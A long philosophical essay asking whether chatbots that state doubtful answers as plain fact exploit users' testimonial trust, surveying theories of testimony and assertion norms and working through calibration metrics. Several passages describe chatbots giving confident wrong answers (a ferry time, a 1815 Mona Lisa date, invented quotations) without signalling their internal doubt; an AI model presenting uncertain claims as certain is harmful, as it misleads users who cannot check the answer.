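# Unwarranted confidence in chatbot answers as exploitation of testimonial trust

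## Trust in what we are told, and the charge against confident chatbots

Chatbots answer questions in ordinary language, and a wrong answer can read exactly like a right one. Suppose a visitor to an island asks a chatbot when the last ferry leaves. The chatbot replies in one fluent sentence that it leaves at 9:40 in the evening, with no source and no sign of doubt. The last ferry actually leaves at 8:40. The visitor believes the answer, lingers over dinner, misses the ferry and has to spend the night on the island.

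Philosophers call it testimony when one person tells another that something is so and the telling serves as a ground for believing it. The term covers a stranger's directions and a doctor's diagnosis as well as statements made in court. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that much of what people know about history, science and politics also comes from testimony. Nobody could check more than a small part of this, so people rely on testimonial trust, a readiness to believe a claim because a speaker has told it, without examining the evidence behind it.

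The visitor showed that kind of trust. The answer gave no reason to believe 9:40 rather than 8:40, except that the chatbot had stated it. If a friend on the island had made up the time, the visitor would have a grievance beyond missing the boat, because the friend took advantage of the visitor's trust. The dispute over confident chatbots is about whether something similar happens when a chatbot states as plain fact what the model's internal signals indicate is doubtful. Do such answers influence people through trust rather than reasons, and if so, is that influence manipulative or exploitative? Most of the concepts and arguments used in this dispute come from a long debate that predates chatbots, about when one person may take another's word.

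### Taking someone's word

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces the argument to David Hume and Thomas Reid. Hume wrote in 1748 that we credit witnesses only because we have observed that their reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this position reductionism, because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. In the modern version, a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if the hearer has positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the speaker's word reliable. The hearer must also have no good, unanswered reason to think the claim false.

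Global reductionists want reasons for thinking that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected that the checking would be circular or endless. If we ask Bill whether Alice's reports are true, and Carly whether Bill's are, we eventually come back to Alice or have to keep asking new people forever. Hardly anyone has the time to confirm enough of medicine or history first-hand, either. Elizabeth Fricker objected to treating testimony as a single thing. People describe their own taste in music accurately but are often much less accurate about politics, so a verdict on testimony in general doesn't show how reliable any particular kind is.

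Local reductionists therefore ask only for reasons to believe this speaker on this occasion. That standard suits the ferry case better, but the visitor would struggle to meet it. Someone who had compared a few dozen of the chatbot's timetable answers with the printed timetables would have such reasons, but a first-time user would have almost none. The same standard is difficult for everyone to meet. A traveller in an unfamiliar country who asks a passer-by the way to the hotel knows almost nothing about the passer-by, and still seems justified in believing the directions. Three-year-olds have had no chance to check their parents' record. Some philosophers add, citing experiments in social psychology, that people are poor at telling when a particular report is false, which would leave them with far fewer justified beliefs than anyone supposed. Fricker answered the point about children by requiring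 positive reasons of adults but not of children who are still developing.

Reid argued in 1764 that if experience taught us to believe others, our belief in them would grow with experience. He observed that it is in fact strongest in childhood, and that experience restrains it. Philosophers who follow Reid, including Coady and Tyler Burge, are anti-reductionists. They hold that a hearer is entitled by default to believe a speaker unless there is good reason for doubt. Burge's principle is that a person may accept what is intelligible and presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to.

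Critics say the default view licenses gullibility, because it seems to let a reader believe an anonymous blogger about anything unless a warning sign turns up. Jennifer Lackey imagined a notebook, dropped by aliens and apparently written in English, which records that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt it, but believing it still seems foolish. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson replied that an anti-reductionist can require hearers to be alert, so that only those who would notice any signs of untrustworthiness are entitled to believe what they are told.

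On that reply, much depends on how an answer is worded. An alert hearer listens for hesitation, which a speaker can express with a hedge such as "9:40, I think, but I'm not sure." A plain assertion, a claim with no marker of certainty or doubt, gives the hearer no such warning. By Burge's principle, the island visitor did nothing wrong, because the sentence was intelligible, it presented 9:40 as the time, and there was no stronger reason against believing it. If there was a fault, it was on the speaker's side.

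### Telling as giving one's word

Reductionists and anti-reductionists both look mainly at the hearer, while a third group of philosophers looks at what the speaker does. In 1946, J. L. Austin compared testifying with promising, in that someone who claims to know a thing without due care may be responsible for the trouble that follows when others rely on it. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, developed this comparison into a theory. On his account, telling a person something is more than asserting it within earshot. The speaker intends the hearer to gain an entitlement to believe the claim simply by recognising this intention. The hearer gains the entitlement only by trusting the speaker, and contrary evidence can defeat it.

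One of Hinchman's cases shows the difference it makes to be addressed by a speaker. A woman tells a man who looks as if he needs the time that it is noon. He has no doubts about her watch, but he doesn't treat her words as a reason to believe it is noon. She may fairly feel slighted, because he refused something she offered him. A bystander who overheard her and shrugged would not have slighted her. Because she addressed the man, he may also demand that she back up her claim, and may complain of having been misled if she can't. On Hinchman's view, the bystander has no such right.

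Speakers can also withdraw the offer, and Hinchman distinguishes two ways of doing so. A speaker might tell a friend that a logical puzzle is older than the friend thinks, then add, "Don't take my word for it, look it up in this book." The speaker still makes the claim but no longer vouches for it. If the speaker instead adds, "Wait, I may be confusing it with another puzzle," that withdraws the claim too. The ferry answer included neither a pointer to a source nor a hedge.

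Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, reached a similar position by arguing that a speaker who tells someone something openly takes responsibility for its truth. This makes the utterance a reason to believe the statement, but a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Lawlor (2019), in *Telling as Joint Action*, quotes Moran's later book, which describes the speaker as "a kind of guarantor" who must take on the role freely. This family of theories is called the assurance view. An assurance is the speaker's implied undertaking to answer for the truth of what they assert.

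Lackey's best-known objection concerns an eavesdropper. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, hidden from both of you, overhears. She knows as much about the friend as you do and is just as good a judge of what people say. You received an assurance and she did not, yet your belief seems no better supported than hers, so the assurance appears to add nothing to the justification. This is a serious problem for a theory of knowledge but less of one for a theory of wrongs. If the shop turns out to be closed, you can complain to your friend, while Evelyn has only herself to blame for acting on a remark meant for someone else. The case against chatbots depends more on this difference in who can complain than on any difference in justification.

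The charge also needs a limit on what trust can do, and Hinchman provides one. Trusting a speaker gives no entitlement to believe them if they are untrustworthy on the subject, or if there is good evidence of their untrustworthiness that the hearer ought to have. Hinchman compares this to memory. A person may believe from memory alone that breakfast was cereal, without first gathering evidence that memory works, but only if their memory is in fact reliable on such matters. *The Epistemology of Testimonial Trust* sets out the dilemma behind this restriction. If an assurance gave a reason to believe regardless of the speaker's reliability, two hopelessly unreliable informants could create reasons by trusting each other. If it gives a reason only when the speaker is reliable, the reliability seems to be enough by itself and trust looks redundant. The restricted version is enough for the charge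 against chatbots, because someone may grant that trust adds little when a speaker is reliable and still object when an unreliable speaker invites it.

Trust also differs from reliance, and the difference determines what kind of complaint is appropriate. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, take the distinction from Annette Baier, for whom trust means accepting that another person could harm you through ill will or indifference while not expecting them to. In an example from an article in The Conversation about an early version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, you may feel betrayed if a neighbour promises to water your tulips and carelessly lets them die, but only disappointed if an automatic sprinkler fails. The article also argues that someone who vouches for rain on a guess lets the listener down even if it does rain,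 because the guarantee was empty. It concludes that ChatGPT offers no assurance in the first place because a program cannot take responsibility, an objection discussed in the next section.

### What a speaker needs before asserting

Someone who guarantees a claim without good grounds is at fault even if the claim turns out to be true, so they must have failed to meet some other standard. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, based that standard on what makes conversation worthwhile. Conversation is cooperative, and people expect contributions that serve its purpose, just as someone baking a cake who asks a helper for sugar does not expect salt. Grice listed two rules of quality: do not say what you believe to be false, and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence."

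Grice noticed that the rule about evidence can conflict with the rule to be as informative as the exchange requires. The island visitor wanted an exact time. A person at the harbour who only half remembered the timetable could not give one without going beyond the evidence, and would probably say "some time after eight, I think". The chatbot gave an exact time without enough evidence and did not indicate that it lacked it. Grice remarked that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead.

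Timothy Williamson gives the strictest of the well-known answers to how much evidence is adequate for an assertion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* states his rule as "One must: assert that p only if one knows that p." Williamson regards the rule as part of what assertion is, much as the rules of chess are part of chess. On this view, asserting something without knowing it is like issuing a command without the authority to do so.

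Much of the support for the view that people should assert only what they know comes from how they talk. "How do you know?" is a fair response to almost any assertion, even if the speaker never claimed to know. A speaker who answers "I think so" or "probably" has replaced the original claim with a weaker one. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true together. Before a large enough lottery is drawn, any given ticket is overwhelmingly likely to lose, yet many people find it out of place to say flatly that it will. If they are right, high probability alone does not justify a plain assertion, which matters for any system whose only grounds for a claim are a probability.

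Other philosophers think Williamson asks too much. Matthew Weiner proposed that an assertion need only be true, pointing out that people can acceptably make predictions without knowing the outcome. Igor Douven and Lackey require only that a claim be rationally credible or reasonable to believe. Goldberg thinks the standard varies with what the parties can reasonably assume about one another's needs and the quality of the available information. Defenders of the knowledge rule reply that someone who asserts what she reasonably but wrongly thinks she knows has broken the rule but has an excuse. That excuse seems weak when the speaker's own grounds already give her reason to doubt the claim.

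*No Norm of Assertion* goes further and denies that assertion has any special rule. On this view, asserting is an action, and whatever is wrong with a baseless claim follows from the general principle that people should not act on badly founded beliefs. The practical result for human speakers is close to Grice's, but it may differ for chatbots because the principle applies to agents with beliefs. A critic who accepts the principle might have to direct the complaint at the people who build and deploy the system.

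### The charge

The key term in the argument against confident chatbots is "warrant", which here means the evidence or reliable ability that entitles a speaker to assert something.

1. To assert something to a person is to invite that person's trust.
2. People owe that trust only where the speaker has warrant for the assertion.
3. Chatbots assert things without warrant.
4. Users believe those answers because the chatbot asserted them, and not because of reasons.
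5. So chatbots, or the companies behind them, exploit their users' trust.

Each step can be disputed. "Whether a chatbot's answer is testimony" examines premise 1, since a program may be unable to invite anything. "Whether confident wording is itself a reason to believe" examines premise 2, because a source with a good overall record might deserve belief even when a particular answer has little support. "How a model's uncertainty gets lost in its wording" examines premise 3, an empirical claim about machines. "How users judge answers they cannot check" and "What hedges and warnings do to reliance" examine the first half of premise 4, that wording is what moves users. The section on confident wording also covers the second half, that being moved by wording amounts to being moved without reasons.

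The step to the conclusion needs separate support. A friend who tells you the time from a stopped watch may invite your trust without a reliable basis and be believed, yet exploit nobody. By contrast, David Simpson, whose 1992 paper Hinchman cites, held that a liar intends to exploit a relation of trust and so commits a kind of betrayal. A chatbot's wrong answer about a ferry falls somewhere between these two cases, and where it falls depends on what manipulation and exploitation require. "When influence through trust counts as manipulation" and "Whether anyone's trust is being exploited" discuss those requirements.

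### Measuring confidence against accuracy

Premises 3 and 4 depend on numbers, and three kinds of confidence are easy to confuse. Model confidence is the probability that an answer is correct, according to the model's internal signals. Expressed confidence is how sure the answer sounds, whether or not it contains words about certainty. User-perceived confidence is the probability that a user gives to the answer being correct after reading it. In the ferry case, model confidence might have been low while the other two were high.

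Researchers judge confidence ratings by two standards. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and the share of answers that turn out correct: of the answers rated 0.8, about 80 per cent should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, finds in each group the distance between average confidence and actual accuracy, and averages those distances, giving larger groups more weight:

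ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × | accuracy_g − confidence_g |

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all groups. A perfect score is zero.

Discrimination is the ability of confidence ratings to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve in question plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area beneath it has a simpler reading. Pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

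AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A score of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one. A score of 0.5 is what coin-flipping would give.

Take a chatbot that answers 100 questions, every one of them in plain assertions.

| Model confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 0.9 |
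| 0.4 | 40 | 16 | 24 | 0.4 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.7 |

In both groups confidence equals accuracy, so the model's ECE is 0. For the AUC, there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them. Another 54 × 6 = 324 pairs tie at 0.9 and 16 × 24 = 384 tie at 0.4. Each of these 708 ties counts as half, which adds 354. The AUC is therefore (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79. The internal signals are well calibrated and separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

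A user who sees only the wording finds all 100 answers equally sure and gives each a confidence of 0.9. The answers therefore form one group with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7, so the user's ECE is 0.20. Every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5. The calibration gap is the difference between the two calibration errors, which is 0.20 here.

A remedy that improves one measure may leave the other unchanged. If a general warning lowered the user's confidence to 0.7 on every answer, the ECE would fall to 0 and the AUC would stay at 0.5. The user would have the right overall level of doubt but would not know which answers to doubt more. A different user who gave 0.99 to the stronger group and 0.8 to the weaker would match the model's AUC of 0.79, since AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, but would have an ECE of about 0.21.

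The norms of assertion divide the same 100 answers differently. Weiner's truth rule, taken alone, allows the 70 right answers, including 16 that the model rated at 0.4, more likely wrong than right. A rule of reasonable belief allows the 60 answers at 0.9, six of them false, and rejects the 40 at 0.4. Williamson's knowledge rule rejects all 30 false answers, because nobody can know a falsehood, and presumably also the 16 that were right by luck. If the lottery cases are a guide, there is some doubt whether even the 54 right answers at 0.9 satisfy his rule. Any rule that requires truth or good grounds rejects the 24 wrong answers at 0.4.

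Overreliance means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. A user who acts on all 100 answers accepts 30 wrong ones, and 24 of those come from the group that the model's signals had marked as doubtful.

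## Whether a chatbot's answer is testimony

The charge that a chatbot's unwarranted confidence exploits trust assumes that asserting something to a person invites that person's trust, and an invitation has to come from someone. If a friend invents a ferry time, a visitor knows whom to blame, but when a chatbot gives the time as 9:40, it is less obvious that anyone has said so. Some philosophers say that nobody testifies when a chatbot answers. Others would widen the idea of testimony to include chatbots, and still others class chatbot answers with thermometer readings. What the visitor can complain about depends on which view is right.

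### An assertion with nobody behind it

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that a machine's outputs are nobody's testimony. It relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to other things. Someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper must accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. The speaker must also be ready to give reasons for the claim and act on it. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child has not really made the claim, because the child does not know that it calls for running away.

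The argument has three steps:

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything.

Sparrow and Flenady support the second step by arguing that we can hold something responsible only if we can conceive of it feeling remorse or suffering punishment. They think no behaviour by a machine could show that it felt remorse and was not just producing the signs of it. Readers who reject this explanation can still accept the argument if they have another reason to deny that machines are responsible agents.

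Brandom also imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as one can infer from a photocell that there is light. But the parrot works only as a measuring instrument, and a listener who is wrong after relying on it cannot blame it. Sparrow and Flenady put AI outputs in the same class. They conclude that a machine's outputs are worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for the machine. People rarely notice this because somebody has usually vouched already. Anyone who reads a thermometer on a harbour wall, for example, is relying on the people who made and installed it. It is much harder to find someone who can vouch for a chatbot, because its answers depend on details of its training that nobody can fully survey. Sparrow and Flenady call this problem the testimony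 gap.

They do not think that a person who vouches for the machine must be able to explain how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it over time and found it reliable. This concession makes "worthless" look too strong. If a harbour master had compared the chatbot's answers with the timetable for a year, the results would be evidence even if the harbour master refused to take responsibility for its next answer. The gap leaves nobody to hold to account, and the visitor's complaint depends more on having someone accountable than on having evidence.

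Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach a similar conclusion without appealing to moral responsibility. They say that something can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are, and only if those who deal with it can sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first test. Further training for correctness may let it pass, but it still fails the second. Álvarez and Espinosa, citing an earlier draft, report that sanctioning requires that others keep track of a speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Generative AI might satisfy the first two requirements. Users who catch a chatbot making errors may leave it for another, and its developer may retrain it, which changes its behaviour much as a damaged reputation changes a person's. But losing credibility is bad for the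 company and not, so far as anyone can tell, for the chatbot.

Butlin and Viebahn also consider the possibility that people use AI systems to make assertions on their own behalf. Courts have begun to treat some chatbots in roughly this way. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a German and a Canadian decision that in effect made companies strictly liable for statements by the chatbots on their own websites. Neither decision came from a high-level court, and the German case is under appeal. A 2025 California law also stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm." If the visitor had asked the ferry company's own chatbot, a court might well treat the answer of 9:40 as the company's statement. The two decisions are less useful against the maker of a general chatbot that answers questions about many companies' ferries. Liability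 also does not show that anyone vouched for the answer. Sparrow and Flenady warn that it can be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they never made and could not have vouched for.

A related argument, from online debates about machine-written text, is that readers want a writer they can follow. They can ask a person what a sentence meant, watch the person's view change, and remember who was wrong last time, but a chatbot's text gives them no one to follow in this way. Critics reply that for many purposes all that matters is whether the text is accurate. That holds for a list of the factors of a large number, which is as good from a machine as from a mathematician because anyone can multiply them together. It does not hold for a hotel review by a guest who never existed, even if the description happens to be accurate. The ferry time, like the factors, is true or false whoever states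 it, but the visitor had no timetable to compare it with and so had to depend on the source.

### Making room for AI-testimony

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces the refusal to count machines as testifiers to three assumptions: a testifier must intend to testify, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something people can trust and not merely rely on. Freiman accepts that chatbots meet none of these conditions. Fricker calls automated announcements of train times "fake testimony", although she allows that passengers can learn from them. Goldberg observes that when a computer gives out false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program, but never the computer.

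A driver who hears a navigation system announce that road 31 is closed still comes to believe that the road is closed. Freiman thinks the theory of instruments does not fit this case well either, because it deals with signs and indicators and the driver heard a sentence. Freiman therefore proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, with three conditions. The output must state a claim or let the hearer infer one. An AI must have generated it, with no other person directly involved in producing or delivering it. And the hearer must experience it much as they would the same statement from a human. A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads does not give AI-testimony, because no AI composed the instruction. Nor does a phone that reads out a text message from the owner's brother, because it only passes on the brother's testimony.

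The ferry answer meets these conditions. Freiman's full definition also requires the claim to be true, because the definition describes how a person gains knowledge from a chatbot. Anyone who uses the idea to criticize chatbot errors has to drop that requirement.

A more serious difficulty is that the condition about the hearer's experience places no obligation on anyone. It makes an answer AI-testimony partly because the answer strikes the user as something a person would say. Questions of responsibility and trust then concern the people and institutions behind the system, and Freiman leaves open how to divide responsibility among so many parties.

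An earlier definition, which Freiman wrote with Boaz Miller, is more useful to a critic. It applies the term "quasi-testimony" to machine outputs designed to resemble testimony, and it ties those outputs to a norm modelled on the norms for human speakers. A passenger who hears a boarding announcement over an airport loudspeaker expects it to be right, and not only because past announcements have been accurate. Álvarez and Espinosa object that one can trace a recorded announcement to people who meant it, whereas nobody can predict exactly what a generative model will produce. That difference is real, but a norm can still apply to the model, because a company that cannot predict each answer can still measure how often the answers are wrong.

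*The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes a norm that does not require the system to have a mind. An output is at fault when its force as an assertion exceeds the system's warrant for it. By this norm, a system that announces "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data has made an unjustified assertion. Sparrow and Flenady would deny that the system has asserted anything, but they would still need some way to describe what is wrong with giving a delivery date without delivery data.

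Two works from 2026 depart from Freiman's middle position in different ways. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends AI testimony outright and argues that the intermediate category of quasi-testimony is unnecessary. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new or revised concepts do much to settle practical questions, such as which AI system to rely on. Bell suggests reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, as scientists reason with analogies. Scientists have to know where an analogy fails, and in the ferry case this one fails the next morning, when the visitor would go back to a human speaker and demand an explanation.

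### Chatbots as characters in a game

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from the view that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, which many theories of language lead to. On some of these theories, words refer to things only through causal or social connections that chatbots lack. On others, words have meaning because a speaker intends to communicate something, or follows a convention and could have done otherwise. If the outputs are meaningless, people who read meaning into them would seem to be deluded, and Mallory wants to avoid that conclusion.

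The best-known case is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist. It repeated what users typed and asked them simple questions about it. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory points out that if she had really believed the program was a person, she would also have believed she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night. She was more probably playing along, like a theatregoer who weeps for a character, and wanted some privacy.

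On this account the text is a prop in a game of make-believe, like a doll that children imagine to be a baby. People can learn about the real world from such games. For example, someone can explain where the town of Crotone is by pretending that Italy is a boot and saying the town is on its arch. Mallory treats a pocket calculator in the same way. Users pretend to ask it a question and read the marks on the screen as an answer. They learn the sum because the marks reliably match the correct result. People can gain knowledge from chatbots in a similar way, which Mallory too calls quasi-testimony. How far to believe a particular chatbot is a separate question that depends on its design and data.

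The best reply is that chatbot outputs are meaningful. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but argue that sentences can have their ordinary meaning without them. They imagine a doctor who points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor's watch has stopped, and the intended patient has swapped rooms with someone else. The nurse treats the wrong patient at the wrong time, but can fairly claim to have followed instructions, because the doctor's words had a meaning the doctor did not have in mind.

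Stone and Stojnić add that critics of chatbots need this point. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays, it quoted lines from them that she had never written. Calling those answers false means reading them as ordinary English. The ferry answer, too, could not have been wrong if it meant nothing. But Stone and Stojnić do not claim that the chatbot means anything by its sentences, so their argument leaves open whether anyone asserted the false sentence on the visitor's screen.

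It is also doubtful that people pretend much when they want information. Mallory concedes that some users believe they are talking to a person. Others may know they are using a program and still ask about the ferry in earnest. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) discusses a later make-believe account by Ruyant, who grants that generated text becomes news or scientific prose once people appropriate it for those purposes. A visitor who plans an evening around 9:40 similarly uses the chatbot's answer as information. Pretending that the chatbot is an expert also does not supply an expert's grounds. Álvarez and Espinosa imagine asking someone who cites Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, how they know it is reliable. The person might reply that it has a good database, but will struggle to explain how they know that.

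### Vetting a source that always sounds informed

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus mainly asks how a reader could decide whether to believe a chatbot's output, and spends little time on what to call it. Magnus argues that chatbots frustrate most of the ways people vet claims they find online.

One way to judge a claim is to consider whether its source is an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be one, because it produces sentences without regard to whether they are true. Another way is to go by the style of the writing. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, since people tend to pick up the knowledge along with the vocabulary. This inference is unreliable for chatbots, because their training gives them the style of experts whether or not the content is right.

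Readers can also ask whether a claim is plausible, but this mostly helps them reject claims. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, one reply said it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Readers can see the mistake without knowing any philosophy, because two of the names don't match. They would have no similar reason to doubt an answer that the last ferry leaves at 9:40 in the evening.

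Testing a chatbot on questions the reader can already answer seems more promising, but it is less reliable than testing a person this way. The test works on a person because their knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does. ChatGPT, however, could give pretty good answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed subject, and terrible ones about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a closely related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name. Similarly, a chatbot that correctly answers a visitor's test questions about a large city's ferries might still mislead them about a small island's. The reader can also consult several sources, but a second chatbot adds little, and a reader who is going to check the printed timetable doesn't need a chatbot.

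Magnus's examples come from the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and the argument about authority is now the most out of date. Magnus described a system with a model of what people write and no independent connection to the world. Stone and Stojnić describe newer systems that retrieve documents and paraphrase them. A chatbot that finds the ferry company's page and links to it gives the visitor something to check. Magnus's point about confidence matters more here. In a person's speech, timidity and confidence reflect how the speaker regards the claim, whereas in a chatbot, according to Magnus, they are parameters "set independently of the claims made." If that is right, an alert hearer who listens for hesitation will learn nothing from its absence. Philosophy alone cannot settle whether it is right, because it is a claim about how the systems behave.

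### The chatbot as an instrument

If the ferry answer is not testimony, it may be more like an instrument reading. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues treat chatbots as tools for thinking and class the beliefs people get from them as a kind of instrumental belief, though different from a belief based on a thermometer. On this view, a chatbot with a good enough record can deserve reliance but not trust.

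Álvarez and Espinosa explain the difference with Paul Faulkner's distinction between predictive and affective trust. Predictive trust is depending on something and expecting it to perform. Affective trust adds the expectation that the other party will be moved by one's dependence on them. A driver can trust a speedometer only predictively. A visitor who thinks "this program usually gets timetables right" trusts the chatbot in the same way. One who thinks "it knows I have a boat to catch, so it would have warned me if it weren't sure" expects consideration that no instrument can show.

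Chatbot answers have, in Heersmink and colleagues' phrase, "the appearance of testimony, without being such", and both main theories of testimony then lead users to misplace their trust. Burge bases a default entitlement to believe what we are told on the idea that intelligible speech comes from a rational source, so a fluent machine seems to deserve belief when it does not. Reductionists require positive reasons for belief, but people count a smooth, confident manner as one such reason, and chatbots have that manner even when they are wrong. In March 2023 one member of the team asked ChatGPT when Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa*. It answered 1815, almost three hundred years after Leonardo's death, though by July it gave 1502. Nothing in the wording of the earlier answer would have alerted someone to the error unless they already knew roughly when Leonardo lived.

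A chatbot is an instrument even if nobody fully understands it, though it is a very odd one. A thermometer measures one quantity, and experts understand it well enough to assure everyone else that it works. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, with uneven reliability, and Heersmink and colleagues doubt that any expert can take responsibility for all its answers. This is a reason to rely on chatbots less, but it does not make them speakers.

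The instrument view can also explain what can go wrong. Suppose a digital thermometer's sensor comes loose. A well-designed thermometer would show a row of dashes, while a bad one would keep displaying 20.0 degrees. The bad one has not lied or broken its word, but its display is misleading, and more so if its circuit had detected the fault. The chatbot with 100 answers has much the same defect, because its wording does not show the uncertainty in its internal signals. Heersmink and colleagues hold that a trustworthy system must signal what it is and is not competent to do. They suggest links to sources and, as the technology matures, confidence scores, but admit that both would interrupt the flow of conversation.

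### The charge without a testifier

If Sparrow and Flenady are right, premise 1 does not apply to chatbots, because the chatbot did not invite the visitor's trust or give any assurance that it could break. The visitor still differs from someone who misjudges the weather by looking at the clouds. Years of dealing with people had taught the visitor to take a plain statement as a sign that someone had grounds for it and would stand by it, and the chatbot's answer triggered that habit.

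*Grounding Without Corrective Control* offers a reason why this might happen. Models inherit the artifacts of testimonial practice without the standing of a testifier, and the paper predicts that training preserves the practice's general patterns better than it preserves who said something or what reasons there were to doubt it. A model might then learn how a timetable announcement sounds but lose the note that the timetable applied only in summer. A chatbot's answer can be compared to a forged letter of reference, where the employer's complaint is exactly that no referee stands behind the letter. But a forger means to deceive, and the lack of a testifier doesn't show that anyone behind a chatbot does.

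The make-believe account leads to nearly the same conclusion. The visitor used a prop to learn about the world, and the prop did not match the world. If the makers offer the game as a way of getting information, saying that the ferry time was only part of the game is a poor defence.

Those who accept AI-testimony can keep more of the complaint's original wording and say that the answer breached a norm of assertion, because it stated 9:40 as fact without good grounds. On Freiman's account, the complaint must still be passed on to the people and institutions behind the system. On the instrument view, it goes to them directly, as a complaint about the display.

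The charge can therefore do without a chatbot that asserts things or invites trust. It would then run as follows:

1. Chatbots word their answers in a way that, among people, indicates that a speaker has warrant.
2. Believing an answer on the strength of such wording is appropriate only where the answer has warrant.
3. Chatbots use the same wording for answers that lack it.
4. Users believe those answers because of the wording, and not because of reasons.
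5. So the people responsible for the wording exploit a habit of trust that users formed among human speakers.

This version is compatible with all three views, but it gives up the idea that the chatbot betrayed anyone. It also makes the argument depend more on how chatbots word their answers and how that wording affects what users believe. If chatbots hedged whenever their internal signals were weak, or if users ignored how sure an answer sounded, the visitor would have little to complain about, even if chatbots were full testifiers. The word "exploit" still needs to be justified, because a designer can build a misleading display by mistake.

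## How a model's uncertainty gets lost in its wording

The revised charge is that chatbots use the same wording for answers that have warrant and answers that lack it. Whether they do depends on how the model's internal signals become the sentence a visitor reads. Researchers look for signs of doubt in the probabilities a model assigns to words, its judgment of whether an answer is true, the confidence figure it gives on request, and the wording of an ordinary answer. Some information is lost at each of these stages, and most of it is lost in the wording.

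### Probabilities over words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the system picks one. Suppose, simplifying a little, that after "The last ferry leaves at" the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to 9:40 and 0.3 to 8:40, and spreads the rest over other times. If the system picks 9:40, the user reads the same sentence they would have read if its probability had been 0.99, with no sign that 8:40 was nearly as likely.

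Multiple-choice questions make it easy to compare these probabilities with the facts, because each answer is a single letter. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six downloadable models on exam questions from 57 subjects. They compared each base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the version its developer had trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. They measured expected calibration error, the average distance between confidence and accuracy. It was 0.04 to 0.10 for the base models and 0.11 to 0.42 for the conversational versions in their normal chat format, although the conversational versions got more questions right. On average, the further training added about 13 percentage points of calibration error, and the chat format added under 3.

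*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models are so well calibrated. Their training penalises them for giving a low probability to the text that actually comes next. If a model put too much probability on the outputs it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the excess. The paper also reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

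A well-calibrated model can still sound certain. Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since the birthday is in autumn. The disagreement between the answers shows that the model didn't know, but a user who saw only one of them would see no sign of doubt. People who write down a birthday usually know it, so the text that models learn from contains many plain dates and few admissions of ignorance. A model that closely imitates this text can spread its probability over dozens of dates and still state each one as fact.

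Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that fits its training text well must make some errors of this kind. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.
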